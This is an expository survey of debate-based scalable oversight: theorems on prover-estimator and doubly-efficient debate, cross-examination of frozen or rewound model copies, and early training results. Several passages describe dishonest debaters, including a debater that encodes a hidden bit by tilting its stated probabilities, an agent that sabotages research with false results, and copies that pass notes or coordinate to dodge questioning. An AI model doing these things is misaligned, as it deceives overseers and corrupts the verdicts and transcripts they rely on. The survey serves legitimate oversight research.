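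Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, she can secure a certain minimum average payoff however Bob plays. They also prove that if she gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that lowers her average payoff in proportion to how often she does so, even when her arguments are unstable and nobody can find the flaws. So an unstable argument can lead the protocol to reject a true claim, but does not let Alice gain by defending a false one.

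Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's if the number of subclaims per round is small. The bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, so no one can run it. The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a Bob.

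The original theorem also contained an error. The 2025 definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, while the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof, and the revised paper lists them as co-authors.

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She had always thought the hard part was recognizing good arguments that resemble obfuscated ones. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the protocol does something similar, since it excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct. She said it did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. Irving agreed and wanted experiments designed to detect obfuscation, since most later studies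 had been too small to do so.

Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often real questions have such evidence and whether a judge could tell that the pieces are independent. For mathematics, the 2026 paper suggests requiring computer-checkable proofs and using prover-estimator debate only for the less exact claims.

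### A simpler protocol and its limit

In October 2026 the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a simpler method with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states outright which subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

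Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds she counted as favourable, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single misreported paper would overturn the majority, so Bob can object to the argument itself.

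With ρ-stable steps, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ over d rounds. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is about one in a thousand, so the debate has to run thousands of times to catch the lie reliably. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each question, not just on average. Bob also has a fixed strategy that works whatever Alice does.

Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. In the formal-logic tree, each claim needs both of its children to be true, so ρ is 2 and the bound is 1/2ᵈ, the same halving as before. A checker that has only this tree to work from needs a number of human judgements proportional to 2ᵈ, even if it can see the whole tree and an honest Bob helps it. Doing better would require knowledge of how people reach their judgements, or a way for Bob to exploit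 the limits on Alice's computing power. The paper leaves open whether Bob could do this.

### From a winning strategy to a trained one

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but training still has to find them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, criticize earlier theory for mostly ignoring this step. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In other cases, each wrong verdict can cause several wrong predictions, so the error rate may stay well above the rate of wrong feedback, whereas an ordinary learner's error rate can settle near it.

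The one attempt to train language models with the full prover-estimator protocol failed before it could test obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate reading-comprehension questions, and larger models to judge the final claims. Bob's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and in a sample debate they stayed near 50% even though he could see the passage. Alice's behaviour hardly changed in training, and some of her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

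Guan and Hou say the result does not refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, but their experiments cannot separate this cause from the models' weakness. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

### A safety case with a blank box

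*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which researchers at the AI Security Institute published in May 2025, shows how much depends on solving this problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company keeps the agent in an offline data centre, trains it by debate and keeps training it this way while it works.

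The sketch assumes that a debate reaches the same answer as a full search of every branch, without doing the search. An obfuscated argument makes the two answers differ, because the full search would expose the flaw and a debate would miss it. The sketch therefore lists "no obfuscated arguments" among its key assumptions and relies on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished, to satisfy it. The theorem it depended on turned out to need the later correction.

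The sketch has a box for evidence that small errors would not change the answers to relevant questions, but its authors left it empty. They argue that unstable questions would make the system less useful but not unsafe, because the protocol would return no answer. They do not claim that current techniques support a strong case.

They also point out that prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination's protection against shifting definitions, and they hope future protocols will combine the two methods. The 2026 version of prover-estimator debate takes a small step in this direction. In the last round, the system asks Alice for the relevant part of her proof without showing her the debate, so all her answers at that level have to come from a single proof. But it does not ask her what the words in her earlier subclaims meant.

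## Protocols for debaters with limited computing time

Before designing prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used a simpler approach to debaters with limited computing time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (first released in November 2023 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024), they restricted debate to computations that the honest debater can carry out itself.

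Let T be the number of steps it takes to answer a question without having to convince anyone, where T grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. The honest debater must be able to win with little more than T steps of work. The judge must do far less work than that and consult people only a fixed number of times. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these limits on the honest debater and the judge. The dishonest debater's computation is unlimited. If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice must have a better than even chance of a "yes" verdict against every possible Bob. If it is no, an honest Bob must keep the chance of a "yes" verdict below even against every possible Alice.

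As in the earlier theory, an oracle stands for human judgement, but in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version the debaters predict what people would say, while the judge asks actual people. Only the judge's questions take up raters' time, so the amount of human feedback needed in training depends on how many questions the judge asks, however long the debaters' computations are. After training, users still run the debate but without raters, and they trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

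The paper's broader definition of cross-examination, described earlier, lets both the judge and the debaters question copies, and lets the judge read only parts of the transcript. Under the 2020 rules, a frozen copy could not know about the later argument, but these copies only have to be unaware of each other. Neither of the paper's main protocols involves asking a copy what a statement meant.

### Two ways to check a long computation

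Suppose first that every human judgement has one definite answer. Besides T, two quantities matter. S is the memory the computation needs, in bits, which is also the length of a full description of its state at one moment, and l is the length of a single question to a person.

Suppose a computation takes a billion steps (T = 10⁹), needs a million bits of memory (S = 10⁶), and uses people's answers to questions of a thousand bits each (l = 10³). At eight bits per character, a description of its state fills about 70 pages, and a question is one sentence long.

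One protocol uses the halving method described earlier, without copies. The debate takes about 30 rounds, and Alice describes each midpoint in full, so she cannot reinterpret it later. An honest Alice runs the computation once. An honest Bob reruns only the stretch in dispute, which halves each round, so he needs about 2T steps in total.

In the other protocol, Alice writes out a record of the whole computation, one bit per step. Bob names a step he says is wrong and the earlier bits it depends on. The judge looks up those bits and redoes the step. If the step is a human judgement, the judge asks a person to make it. Most steps depend on only a few bits, but a human judgement can depend on l bits. Each bit has an address of log T bits, or about 30, and reading the addresses accounts for most of the judge's work.

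| | Halving | Full record and one objection |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes | About 30 states of a million bits each | One record of a billion bits |
| Judge's work | About S log T | About l log T |
| Judge's work in the example | 30 million bits, or 2,000 pages | 30,000 bits, or two pages |
| Questions to people | One | One |
| Honest debater's work | About T log T | About T log T |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are only rough, but the full-record protocol requires about a thousand times less work from the judge than halving does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the best known method for checking a single prover, in which the judge's work grows with S². S² is 10¹² in this example, so running the whole computation would be less work for the judge. The single-prover method also fails when the computation includes human judgements.

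The paper presents the full-record protocol as debate with cross-examination, but nobody in the protocol questions a copy of a debater. The protocol works because Alice must finish the record before Bob chooses which part to challenge, so she cannot fit any of it to his objection, and because the judge needs to read only the disputed part. The judge could instead ask separate copies of Alice for the disputed bits, as in the table of a trillion cells. But copies are necessary only when the record is too long to write down, and the limit on T prevents this by keeping the record to polynomial length.

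### When people disagree

Raters often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a human judgement as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. The computation then has random steps, and Alice claims that it ends in "yes" with a probability of at least two-thirds.

The full-record protocol fails here, because Alice could write a record in which every judgement happens to go her way. Each answer would be one that some people really give, so Bob could not point to a wrong step, although the whole record would be an absurd run of luck. Somebody has to draw the outcomes fairly, and neither debater can be trusted to do it alone. The protocol for random judgements therefore works like this:

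1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1, given the record so far.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum.
4. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
5. Bob may object to the probability Alice stated. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share answering "yes" is close enough to her figure. If it is not, Bob wins.
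6. If Bob never objects, the last bit of the record is the verdict.

The copies matter in steps 2 and 3. Suppose Alice has stated a probability of 0.75 and needs the next bit to be 1, and the copy of Bob has given 0.90. If the copy of Alice knew this, it could answer 0.30 to make the sum 1.20 and the result 0.20. But it does not know Bob's number, and if that number is truly random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the copy of Alice answers. For the same reason, a dishonest Bob cannot bias the result against an honest Alice.

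In 2020, the purpose of questioning copies was to make a debater settle on a meaning or contradict itself. In this protocol, nobody compares the copies' answers, and a contradiction between them would mean nothing. Any trusted source of random numbers would work as well. When Irving wrote the protocol in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, he replaced the copies with a built-in random draw (Irving 2023, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*).

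Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan that tells Alice to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters about that one study, and nobody has to check the rest of the review.

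### How much small errors may matter

Each probability Alice states is an estimate, and over T steps, errors of only 1/T each could add up to a large change in the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no judgement's probability changes by more than ε, the probability that the computation ends in "yes" changes by less than K × ε.

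The average of a population's answers to a yes-or-no question barely changes if a few people answer differently. But whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even depends on every person's answer, so a tiny error rate makes it meaningless.

A majority vote can resemble either case. Suppose a computation asks 101 random people the same question and goes with the majority. If 90% of people would say "yes", K is about 2. If opinion is nearly even, so that the majority says "yes" about two times in three, raising each person's chance of a "yes" by one percentage point raises the majority's chance by about seven points, so K is at least 7. For close votes like this, K grows with the square root of the number of people asked. The judge's sample grows with K², so it grows as fast as the number of people asked, and the debate saves no human effort. This is consistent with Brown-Cohen and colleagues'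 condition that K must be small compared with the square root of T for a real saving.

### Twenty million judgements

The theorem says that the judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², whatever the length of the computation. For a fixed K this number is constant, but the constant is large. When Bob objects, the judge draws

r = 192 × d² × log 100, with d = 150 × K

where the logarithm is the natural one. For K = 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500, and log 100 is about 4.6, so r is about 19.9 million. If each judgement takes 30 seconds, that is about 80 years of full-time work for one person, all to settle one objection. When judgements had definite answers, the judge needed only one. For the nearly even vote among 101 people, the formula gives about a billion.

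The number of judgements is so large partly because the judge has to measure opinion very precisely. With d = 150, Alice loses if the measured share differs from her figure by 1/600 or more. If she says 75%, the measured share must be between about 74.8% and 75.2%. The proof also uses more judgements than necessary. By the usual formula for survey samples, about two million would give the same accuracy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to keep the constants small.

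The result is still useful for showing how the number of human judgements grows. A computation with a trillion steps needs no more of them than one with a million, provided K stays the same. For smaller tasks, though, the protocol uses human judgements inefficiently. If a task includes 10,000 judgement calls, 20 million answers are enough to ask 2,000 people about each one.

The honest debater is also guaranteed only a 3/5 chance of winning, even when it plays perfectly. Irving said in a discussion of the theorem that the exact figure does not matter as long as it is above one half, because repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict makes an error as unlikely as one wants. At 3/5, about 130 debates give a 99% chance of the right verdict.

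Honest play requires little computation only by the standards of complexity theory. In the proof, each honest debater estimates every probability by simulating up to 192 × d² × log(100T) human answers, which is about 110 million per step for K = 1 and a billion steps. A language model could perhaps state the probability directly, but its estimate would need to be just as accurate.

The Lean version uses different constants, and the paper recommends trusting those if in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of human judgements each player uses, but not memory or other computing time. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger than the paper's because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the question being debated, rather than for every question of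 the same kind.

### What the protocol gains and gives up

In the earlier proofs, an honest debater could win by searching through every possible answer, which no real system could do. In the 2023 protocols, honest debaters with limited time can beat opponents with unlimited time. Obfuscated arguments don't prevent this, because the honest debater can check the whole record itself and find the faulty step.

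The protocols require someone to write such a record. To support the dishonest claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, for example, Alice would have to write out a check of every candidate, which no debater could produce or read. The protocols do not cover such claims, nor do they cover NEXP or, as far as anyone knows, even PSPACE. Li and colleagues describe the class of problems the protocols handle as more limited than that of prover-estimator debate, in which debaters can argue about a tree of claims that neither could check in full.

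In an extension of the protocols, Alice first proposes a solution and a justification for it, and the debaters then argue over whether the justification holds. For example, the researcher could ask only whether caffeine improves learning and leave Alice to write the plan. This version covers problems whose solutions people could verify with a long enough review, the counterparts of NP and MA when the checker can consult human judgement. Barnes and Christiano had identified the same limit in 2020. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a good plan, so it doesn't count the work of finding one.

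Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that a very capable AI system might reach a correct answer by a fairly short computation that no person could follow, leaving no record for people to check. They ask whether an intermediate model could cover such cases while still giving the honest debater an efficient strategy. They acknowledge that assuming debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question may overestimate them.

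Their last concern is that the human judgements may be wrong. The protocol treats the share of people who say "yes" as the truth. In the caffeine example, Alice wins by predicting what the raters will say about a study, even if most raters misunderstand the statistics. Allowing for disagreement among raters does not help when most of them make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate can still work if the oracle gives wrong answers to a limited number of questions.

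*How to Avoid Debate* gives a partial answer that uses a single model and no opponent. It covers computations whose result stays the same when a small share ε of the human judgements are wrong. The model first sends a checksum, a short number computed from the full list of questions and answers, which makes the list hard to change later. The judge then checks a sample of the entries with real people. In the version that needs the fewest human judgements, their number is proportional to 1/ε, so a computation that tolerates 1% wrong answers needs a constant multiple of 100 judgements.

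The sampling method cannot handle a computation in which one wrong judgement changes the result, because a sample would usually miss it. The full-record protocol can handle such a computation because Bob points to the wrong judgement.

### Cross-examination without copies

By 2026 some of the same researchers were using "cross-examination" to mean only the full-record idea, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

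Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be any length, because the measure counts only what the judge reads.

Their main tool is the circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one, for example by outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. In the protocol described earlier, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge knows how the gates connect, so it can use Bob's pointer to find that gate's inputs. It reads log(size) + 3 bits in total, where size is the number of gates and the logarithm is to base 2. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

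Another of their protocols works better for shallow circuits. The debaters walk back from the circuit's output to one of its inputs, taking turns to choose which wire to follow. The judge reads every choice and the final input bit, so the number of bits read is the circuit's depth plus one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of a thousand, that is 1,001 bits instead of 23.

For a large problem, no protocol can let the judge read many fewer than 23 bits. Each bit the judge reads determines which of two places it reads next, so across all possible debates, a judge that reads k bits can read fewer than 2ᵏ different places. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must read about 20. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most three bits.

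The 23 bits are enough to check something like whether 1 and 0 combine to 1, but a human judge deciding a question about a contract clause or a study would have to read at least a sentence of text. The measure also depends on Alice being able to write out the judge's whole check gate by gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a large language model whose workings the debaters cannot use, when the computation includes questions of human value, or when the debaters have limited computing time.

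The same term therefore covers quite different procedures.

| Procedure | Who answers questions | What limits the dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 rules for people debating physics | A frozen copy of the opponent | It has to fix a meaning before it knows the attack |
| 2023 full-record protocol | Nobody | It has to write the whole record before the objection |
| 2023 protocol for random judgements | Separate copies of both debaters | It cannot choose the random outcomes |
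| 2026 circuit protocol | Nobody | It has to write the output of every gate before the objection |

A result for one row does not automatically apply to another. The 2023 and 2026 theorems are not evidence that questioning frozen copies solves the ambiguity problem, because every statement in their models is a bit or a number with one fixed meaning.

### Winning honestly while passing on a message

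All of these theorems are about the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, ask what else a debater can do while still earning a correct verdict. In one of their examples, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe can choose true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

They make this precise with the 2023 protocol for random judgements, in which Alice has some freedom because her probabilities only have to be approximately right. Suppose she wants to pass on one hidden bit, such as whether neglect caused the damage. If the bit is "yes", she adds a tiny amount Δ to every probability she states, and if it is "no", she subtracts Δ. The record then contains slightly more or fewer 1s than it should. No single step reveals the bit, but the difference adds up over the steps.

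An honest Bob objects only when Alice's figure differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d), which is 1/300 for K = 1. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), or 1/2,400 for K = 1, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation ends in "yes". They also prove that the information leaked grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T until the whole message has leaked.

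Suppose each step of a computation is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1, and Δ is just under 1/2,400. After a million steps, the record should contain about 500,000 ones, and the tilt adds or removes about 417. Chance typically shifts the count by around 500, so a reader who counts the ones can guess the hidden bit correctly about 80% of the time. After ten million steps, the reader would be right more than 99% of the time.

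A larger Δ passes the message on in fewer steps but makes an objection more likely, and Alice loses if there is one. An objection can itself leak the message. For example, an honest estimate from ten simulated answers is always a multiple of 0.1, so if Alice's tilt is 0.03 and the judge sees her report 0.73, the judge can infer that the honest estimate was 0.70 and the hidden bit is "yes".

The attack works only if the reader knows roughly what the untilted probabilities were. Holland and colleagues also let the judge see the whole record when nobody objects, whereas the judge in the 2023 protocol needs only the record's last bit. In practice, the leak would matter most with readers other than the judge, since companies may keep transcripts for audits or reuse them as data. Holland and colleagues recommend examining what a transcript reveals as well as whether its verdict is right.

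The proposed defence lets Bob object to a drift over the last W steps as well as to a single step. The judge then estimates the true probability at each of those steps and adds up the differences from Alice's figures. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of W, while the sum of a steady tilt grows in proportion to W. Under this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, and an Alice who steadily tilts her figures by 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150.

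To catch a tilt of 1/2,400 when K = 1, the check needs a window of 256 steps. If each step is a human judgement, the formula for the judge's sample requires about 11 billion answers. Alice can respond with a smaller tilt, which still adds up over a long computation. Keeping Δ² × T below 1 for a billion steps would take a window of about 44,000 steps. She could also push her probabilities up in odd-numbered steps and down in even-numbered ones. The differences would then cancel in the judge's sum, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the message. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the steady tilt they studied, not that it keeps a transcript free of hidden messages.

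## Keeping the copies apart, scoring their answers, and what trials with language models show

Questioning frozen copies of a debater exposes a shifting argument only if the copies know nothing of the later debate and the judge can tell a real contradiction from an ordinary mistake. The complexity results assume both conditions hold, but developers who run such debates with language models would have to ensure that they do.

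### What keeps copies of a language model apart

A frozen copy has the same weights as the debater, but its text ends just after the statement being questioned, so it has no record of what came later. That is better isolation than a judge can usually get. According to *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), which covers checking logical proofs by questioning two provers, practical uses of such methods always require some trust, because the judge cannot check that a prover has no memory or that two provers are independent.

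AI systems are a special case because the developer controls the computer the prover runs on. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines a kind of proof in which the judge may restore a model to any earlier state any number of times. Mathematically, the model is then a function that gives one reply to each sequence of messages. The guarantee holds for any such function, including one designed to deceive, as long as each reply depends only on the messages the copy has received.

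Their method uses restored copies in place of a long written record:

1. The model carries out a computation that includes many human judgements. It records every judgement and intermediate result privately, in a code that makes any two different records differ in many places.
2. The model does not send the record. The judge saves the model's state at this point.
3. To read one position in the record, the judge restores the saved state and asks for that position alone.
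4. The judge uses a few positions to check that the record is consistent. It then picks some of the judgements at random and compares the model's answers with those of real people.

No copy receives the judge's other questions, so it cannot adjust its reply to fit them. The method needs no honest opponent, but it works only for computations that still give the right result when some judgements are wrong. If a wrong result would require more than 1% of the judgements to be wrong, the judge checks 180 of them, and a cheating model succeeds at most one time in three.

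Theorists used to get a similar effect with a second prover, much like the teammate that OpenAI's researchers proposed for debates between people. The main prover answers all the judge's questions, and the second answers one of them, picked at random. If the judge asks 50 questions, this checks only one in 50, and the chance of catching a liar shrinks in proportion. Restored copies avoid this loss because a separate copy gives each answer.

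Guan and colleagues tested the method with ordinary programs as the prover. As in the 2018 debate experiment, a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels stood in for human judgement. The computation showed the classifier up to 67 million random six-pixel views of an image and took a majority vote. The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 of the classifier's verdicts to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result near one in a trillion. Producing the proof took about 60 times as long as the computation. The test shows that the mechanism of restoring copies works when every answer is a bit with one meaning, but it did not involve words whose meaning a debater could dispute.

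### What can still pass between copies

The most direct way for information to leak between copies is through storage outside the model. Guan and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if a cheating prover can reach storage that the judge does not rewind. A debater that can write files, use a search tool or post to a web page could leave a note in round 5 recording which step is under attack, and a copy restored to round 2 could read it. To prevent this, developers would have to restore the debater's whole working environment along with its text. Guan and colleagues note that this is possible for programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the operator can save.

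Notes a debater wrote before the restored moment are mostly harmless. If the debater has written privately that "safe" means safe at the usual dose, every copy will read the note and answer accordingly, which is the commitment cross-examination is meant to produce. A secret random number is the exception, because the copies can use it to agree on answers that the opponent cannot predict.

The question itself can also carry information. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) points to a gap in the standard theory, in which one judge talks to all the provers. The questioner in a debate is in a similar position because it has read the whole transcript and writes to each copy in turn. If it asks, "Does 'safe' mean safe at any dose, as your case against monitoring requires?", the copy can infer which step is being challenged. A neutral question reveals less, but it still reveals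 something. In the debate about primes, the copy can tell from a question about "between" in terms of <, > and = that the endpoints matter, but not whether its opponent will attack the count or the sum.

An honest questioner has good reason to word its questions neutrally, but a dishonest one may ask a leading question in the hope that the honest debater's copy will go along with it. Language models may be prone to going along with such questions. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, reports another researcher's observation that AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree.

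Copies can also agree without communicating, because they have the same habits. Suppose honest debaters usually attack the claim that the drug is safe and rarely attack the step from safety to no monitoring. Copies of the dishonest debater may all guess this and answer "usual dose", the reading on which the drug is safe. If the honest debater asks before it objects, it hears "usual dose" and attacks the step from safety to no monitoring instead. If it has already challenged the drug's safety and the debate has moved there, the answers fit the defence and reveal no contradiction. The honest debater should therefore ask about a claim before deciding how to attack it.

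Agreement among ten copies shows that the debater has settled on a meaning, but it is not evidence that the claim is true, since all ten may have learned the same error in training.

### Telling a lie from a slip

The theory assumes that honest copies always give the same answer. Real models sometimes misread a question or choose a careless word. Suppose a debater's copies have two possible answers to a question and give the rarer one with probability p. If ten copies answer independently, the chance that both answers appear is

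1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − p¹⁰

The table gives this chance for several debaters, along with the chance that each answer appears at least three times.

| Debater | Share of the rarer answer | Both answers appear in ten | Each appears at least three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest, split evenly between two meanings | 50% | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| Dishonest, leaning to one meaning | 30% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Dishonest, nearly committed | 10% | 0.65 | 0.07 |
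| Honest, with occasional slips | 5% | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Honest, with rare slips | 1% | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

Under the 2020 rules, a debater may ask roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. An honest debater that slips in 5% of its answers will give its opponent a contradiction to quote in 40% of cases. If the opponent asks ten times about each of five statements, the chance of at least one slip rises to 92%. Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater can lose the whole debate over a single contradiction. If every slip lost the debate, an honest debater questioned ten times would have to slip in no more than about 1% of its answers to reach the team's 90% target, even if it never lost for any other reason.

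One quoted contradiction is weak evidence. If a judge thinks a debater is equally likely to be nearly committed to a lie (split 90/10) or honest but slipping 5% of the time, seeing a contradiction from ten tries should raise the judge's probability of the lie only from 50% to 62%. A judge who sees all ten answers is much better able to recognise a debater that is really undecided, because a five-five split is about 4,000 times as likely from an evenly split debater as from an honest one with the same 5% slip rate, while a nine-one split is about 16 times as likely from the honest one.

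So the system running the debate should report the count with the quotation. Barnes and colleagues' rules do not require this, and it would give the judge very little more to read. The accused debater could also answer a damaging quotation by asking its own frozen copies the same question and showing how many agree with it.

Counting odd answers does not reliably separate a nearly committed liar from an honest debater that sometimes slips. Even with a hundred answers, a rule that condemns any debater with eight or more odd answers would miss 21% of the liars that split their answers 90/10 and condemn 13% of the honest debaters that slip 5% of the time. But a debater that gives one meaning 90% of the time is close to being committed, so the honest debater can treat the usual answer as the real one and attack the step that fails under it, without relying on the contradiction.

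These figures assume that the copies make their mistakes independently. If a badly worded question misleads every copy in the same way, all ten will give the wrong answer, and the honest debater will appear firmly committed to a claim it wasn't making.

How the system restores a copy also affects what repeated questions can reveal. In the model of Guan and colleagues, the saved state includes the debater's random choices, so a copy always gives the same answer to the same question. This keeps an honest debater from contradicting itself when asked a question twice, but it does the same for a dishonest one. The questioner then has to reword the question to look for contradictions, and a different answer proves less because the new wording may change the question's meaning.

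The same difficulty arises in detecting false statements from language models. The method in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) rewrites a prompt in several ways, for example by splitting it into smaller questions. Another model compares each passage of the original answer with a reference answer and labels the passage "yes", "no" or "neutral" depending on whether it agrees with the reference. A debate could use similar labels so that one copy answering "dog" and another answering "canine" would not count as a contradiction.

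The judge also has to notice the contradiction. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) includes a test of this with 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places. For each set, the model could either name a relation between two places or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o caught 15% of the inconsistencies, Llama-3-8B caught 9%, and the reasoning model o4-mini caught 99%. Those models are no longer current, but a small, cheap model used as the judge may still miss a conflict between two quotations.

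### Obscure questions and reversed questions

The chance of a slip depends on the question, which the opponent picks. A dishonest debater can look for a question on which honest copies split 80/20. Ten tries will then produce a contradiction 89% of the time. Readers of the 2020 write-up worried about this when they discussed yes/no questions to teams of two. Frozen copies make such questions easier to find, because the questioner can try many of them with little effort and out of the judge's sight.

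Scoring would have to rely mostly on a rule about relevance. The structure of the ambiguity problem suggests that a contradiction should count only if one of the two answers makes some step of the debater's own argument fail. If two copies disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, the contradiction should not count against a claim about icebergs, because neither answer affects that claim. A disagreement about whether "the iceberg" includes the air should count, because the answer determines which step is false. The rule would need its own enforcement, since, as one reader pointed out, a debater caught in a contradiction will argue that it is irrelevant.

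Yes/no questions have a different weakness. Copies with a habit of answering "yes" will never contradict each other if they all get the same wording. Asking some copies whether the claim covers any dose, and others whether it is limited to the usual dose, exposes the habit because both questions get a "yes". Reversing the question this way doesn't make an honest debater much more likely to contradict itself. If it slips on 5% of answers to either form, five such pairs produce at least one contradiction 39% of the time, about the same as ten identical questions. This assumes that the reversed question is no harder to read, but adding "not" can easily make it harder.

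### What training would reward

Barnes and colleagues had two worries about training a model that starts out neither perfectly honest nor perfectly consistent, even with a good scoring rule.

Their first worry was that a debater wants its copies to agree with each other and still surprise the opponent, so training may have no stable outcome to reach. They thought their rock-paper-scissors game, in which a team loses if its two members play different moves, had no equilibrium. This can be proved if the game is a draw when both teams mismatch.

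Teammates are copies, so they choose with the same probabilities but cannot coordinate their random choices. Any team that mixes its moves will sometimes mismatch, so whatever the opponents do, it would do better by always playing its best move against them. In an equilibrium, both teams would therefore play fixed moves. But every fixed move loses to another, so there is no equilibrium. If one team plays rock, the other switches to paper, then the first switches to scissors, and the cycle continues. Playing fully at random doesn't help either, because a team that always plays rock beats a fully random team seven times out of nine and loses only once in nine.

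In a debate, the moves might be the meanings a debater can give a disputed word, and the model in training might keep shifting from one favoured meaning to another. Nobody has shown that this happens with language models.

The second worry was that the rules reward complete honesty but may not reward small steps toward it. The figures above show a version of this. If the judge punishes any contradiction in ten answers, a debater that moves from an even split to a 70/30 split only lowers its chance of exposure from 99.8% to 97%, so it gains almost nothing from being noticeably more consistent. Scoring the share of pairs of answers that disagree would reward such changes much more evenly. On average that share is 50% for an even split, 42% for 70/30, 18% for 90/10 and 2% for 99/1. But a debater can easily fake consistency with a vague answer that every copy repeats, so such a score could only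 supplement the judge's verdict.

A reader of the write-up suggested that training alone might supply the missing incentive. If both debaters lie and many debates end when somebody exposes a lie, the debater that lies more often usually gets caught first. Suppose one debater tells a lie that its opponent can expose in 10% of rounds, the other does so in 20%, and the debate continues until a round in which exactly one of them is caught. The debater that lies less then wins 69% of the time. The reader added that this depends on how much judges reward correct nitpicking about irrelevant points.

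### Could the two debaters share their thoughts?

Cross-examination also depends on each debater knowing whatever the other knows. A reader of the write-up objected that identical copies need not have the same thoughts. If two copies raced to solve different puzzles, each would put all its effort into its own, and neither would know what the other had worked out, even if both could see both puzzles and read each other's reasoning. Likewise, a dishonest debater may know the weak points of its argument much better than an opponent who has spent its effort on the honest case.

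The reply was that the debaters could share activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text, as well as weights. One model would read the debate once, and two small output stages, or one stage used twice, would write the two sides' statements from the same activations. The honest side would then also have access to anything the model had worked out about the dishonest argument. The person who replied was fairly uncertain about this, but less uncertain than about whether anything in this general direction would work.

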